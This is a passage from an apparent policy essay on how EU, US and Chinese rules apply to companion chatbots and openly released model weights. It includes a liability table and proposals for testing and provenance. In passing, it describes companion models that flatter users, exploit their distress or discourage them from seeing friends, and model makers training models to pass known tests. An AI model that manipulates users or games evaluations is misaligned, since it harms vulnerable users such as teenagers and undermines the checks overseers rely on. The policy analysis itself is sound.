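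Lawmakers had also proposed nearly 100 state chatbot bills by August, according to Ambrose (2026) in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*. A New York Senate bill would prohibit companion features considered unsafe for minors. Two bills in Congress depend on a company controlling the child's access to the model. The CHATBOT Act would require a family account when a provider knows that a user is under 13, as eWeek's *CHATBOT Act Would Force AI Vendors to Build Parental Controls* reports, and the GUARD Act would require age verification for chatbot users.

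### China's rules for services

China has gone furthest in regulating emotional dependence on chatbots. At the end of 2025, the government published draft rules that Singer and Sheehan (2026) described as targeting addiction and other psychological harms. Five agencies issued the final rules, which took effect on July 15, 2026, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026).

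The duties fall on service providers. Latham & Watkins explain that providers must assess safety and report to the authorities before launching a human-like service, and again when it reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. A small company with a very popular app would reach thresholds like these, but a model that a million people had each downloaded to run on their own computers would not, unless someone was also providing them with a service.

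### One companion model and three people

Suppose a hobbyist fine-tunes an open model to play a devoted companion and releases the weights for free. A start-up puts the model in an app that it offers in Europe, the United States and China. A 15-year-old downloads the same weights and talks to the model at home.

| Law | Hobbyist | Start-up | Who is responsible for the teenager's copy |
|---|---|---|---|
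| EU bans on manipulation | Probably no duty, without a complete system or commercial activity | Must comply as the chatbot's provider | Probably nobody |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | No duty, because the fine-tuning used too little compute | No duty, unless it retrains the model on a large scale | The original developer, but only for the base model |
| California's SB 243 | Probably no duty, without a platform | Must comply as an operator | Nobody |
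| New York's companion law | Probably no duty for weights alone | Must comply if the app fits the definition | Nobody |
| China's rules | Probably no duty, without a service | Must comply for its service in China | Nobody |
| Proposed KIDS Act | Unclear | Would have to assess risks before deployment | Probably nobody |
| Proposed Digital Fairness Act | Probably no duty, because a hobbyist is not a trader | Would have to offer an off switch | Nobody |

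These answers are interpretations of the definitions, and a court could disagree. Several answers in the first column would change if the hobbyist charged for access or released a complete app.

In California, the start-up must have a protocol for referring the teenager to a crisis service if they tell the companion that they want to hurt themselves. It might do this with a filter that scans the conversation and displays a phone number. The hobbyist's file doesn't include that filter, so at home the teenager gets only the model's own reply. Kirgis and colleagues found a similar gap between GPT-4o's API and its app.

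The start-up might also discover that the model discourages users from seeing their friends. It would then have legal reasons to correct its own copy, but none of these laws clearly requires it to warn the hobbyist or others who downloaded the file.

### Proposals that could affect private copies

Lawmakers could regulate the teenager's copy more easily through the website that distributes it. They could go further than shared lists of banned models and require hosting sites to test popular chat models for manipulation. Nearly all of Hugging Face's downloads come from roughly 44,000 repositories, many of which are not chatbots. Testing all of them at an hour each would take 44,000 machine-hours. Larger models would take longer, but a big company could afford the testing.

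It is less clear what a repository should do with the results. There is no agreed sycophancy score that would justify removing a model, and makers could train their models to pass a known test. EU law generally shields hosts from liability for what users upload. Morrison Foerster's *European Digital Compliance* describes a court ruling that a host can lose this protection through either knowledge of the material or control over it. A repository that tests models may learn of problems it then has to act on, so it has a reason not to test unless the law requires it.

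Requiring provenance records would put a smaller burden on repositories. A fine-tuner might have to name the base model, the training data and any model that wrote the examples. Chae and colleagues' finding that current model cards are inadequate supports such a requirement, as does the Open Source Initiative's call for disclosure of training data. However, a hobbyist can't document a parent model whose training data is secret, so the requirement would have to start with that model's developer. Unpaid makers might also stop sharing or move to sites that don't require records. Even an accurate record would not show how the model behaves.

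Testing before release is more promising for private users, because any improvement to the weights goes with the file. Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Proposed EU KIDS Act* (2026) supports duties on providers and calls for independent verification of the protections for children. The U.S. Senate's *SAFE KIDS Act* (2026) proposes independent audits of chatbots, and a House bill would make developers regularly assess the risk of emotional dependence, according to Whitford (2026). JCOTS's *Supplementary Report* (2026), written for Virginia's legislature, includes options for independent oversight.

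One of the AI Act's new bans on sexual images, in force since December 2, 2026, could serve as a template for such a duty. It can apply when a system's training makes the prohibited output foreseeable and reproducible and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. A similar rule for manipulation could require developers to test whether their models exploit distress, and to correct any that do, before publishing the weights. To cover open models, the rule would have to apply to the release of weights as well as to complete systems.

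Emotional dependence is much harder to test for than a prohibited image, though. Roeingh asks how a provider can detect harm that may emerge only after weeks of conversations that each look harmless. Ambrose warns that a patchwork of state laws would be difficult to follow, and prefers transparency, targeted safeguards and parental controls. McQue (2026) reports in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that companies also want exceptions. A testing duty that exempted the largest general-purpose chatbots would miss many of the models whose replies other developers train on. Fine-tuning can also undo a developer's work after release, so the duty would most help people who download the original file.

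The remaining option is to leave private use alone, as the AI Act mostly does. An adult who wants a flattering model at home harms few other people, and enforcing a rule against it would require monitoring private conversations. Many people run models locally to keep those conversations private. The case for leaving private use alone is weaker for the teenager, who may not recognize the risk. Parental controls could help, but on a home computer they have to be in the operating system or the program that runs the model, and a teenager who can install a model may also be able to install a different program.
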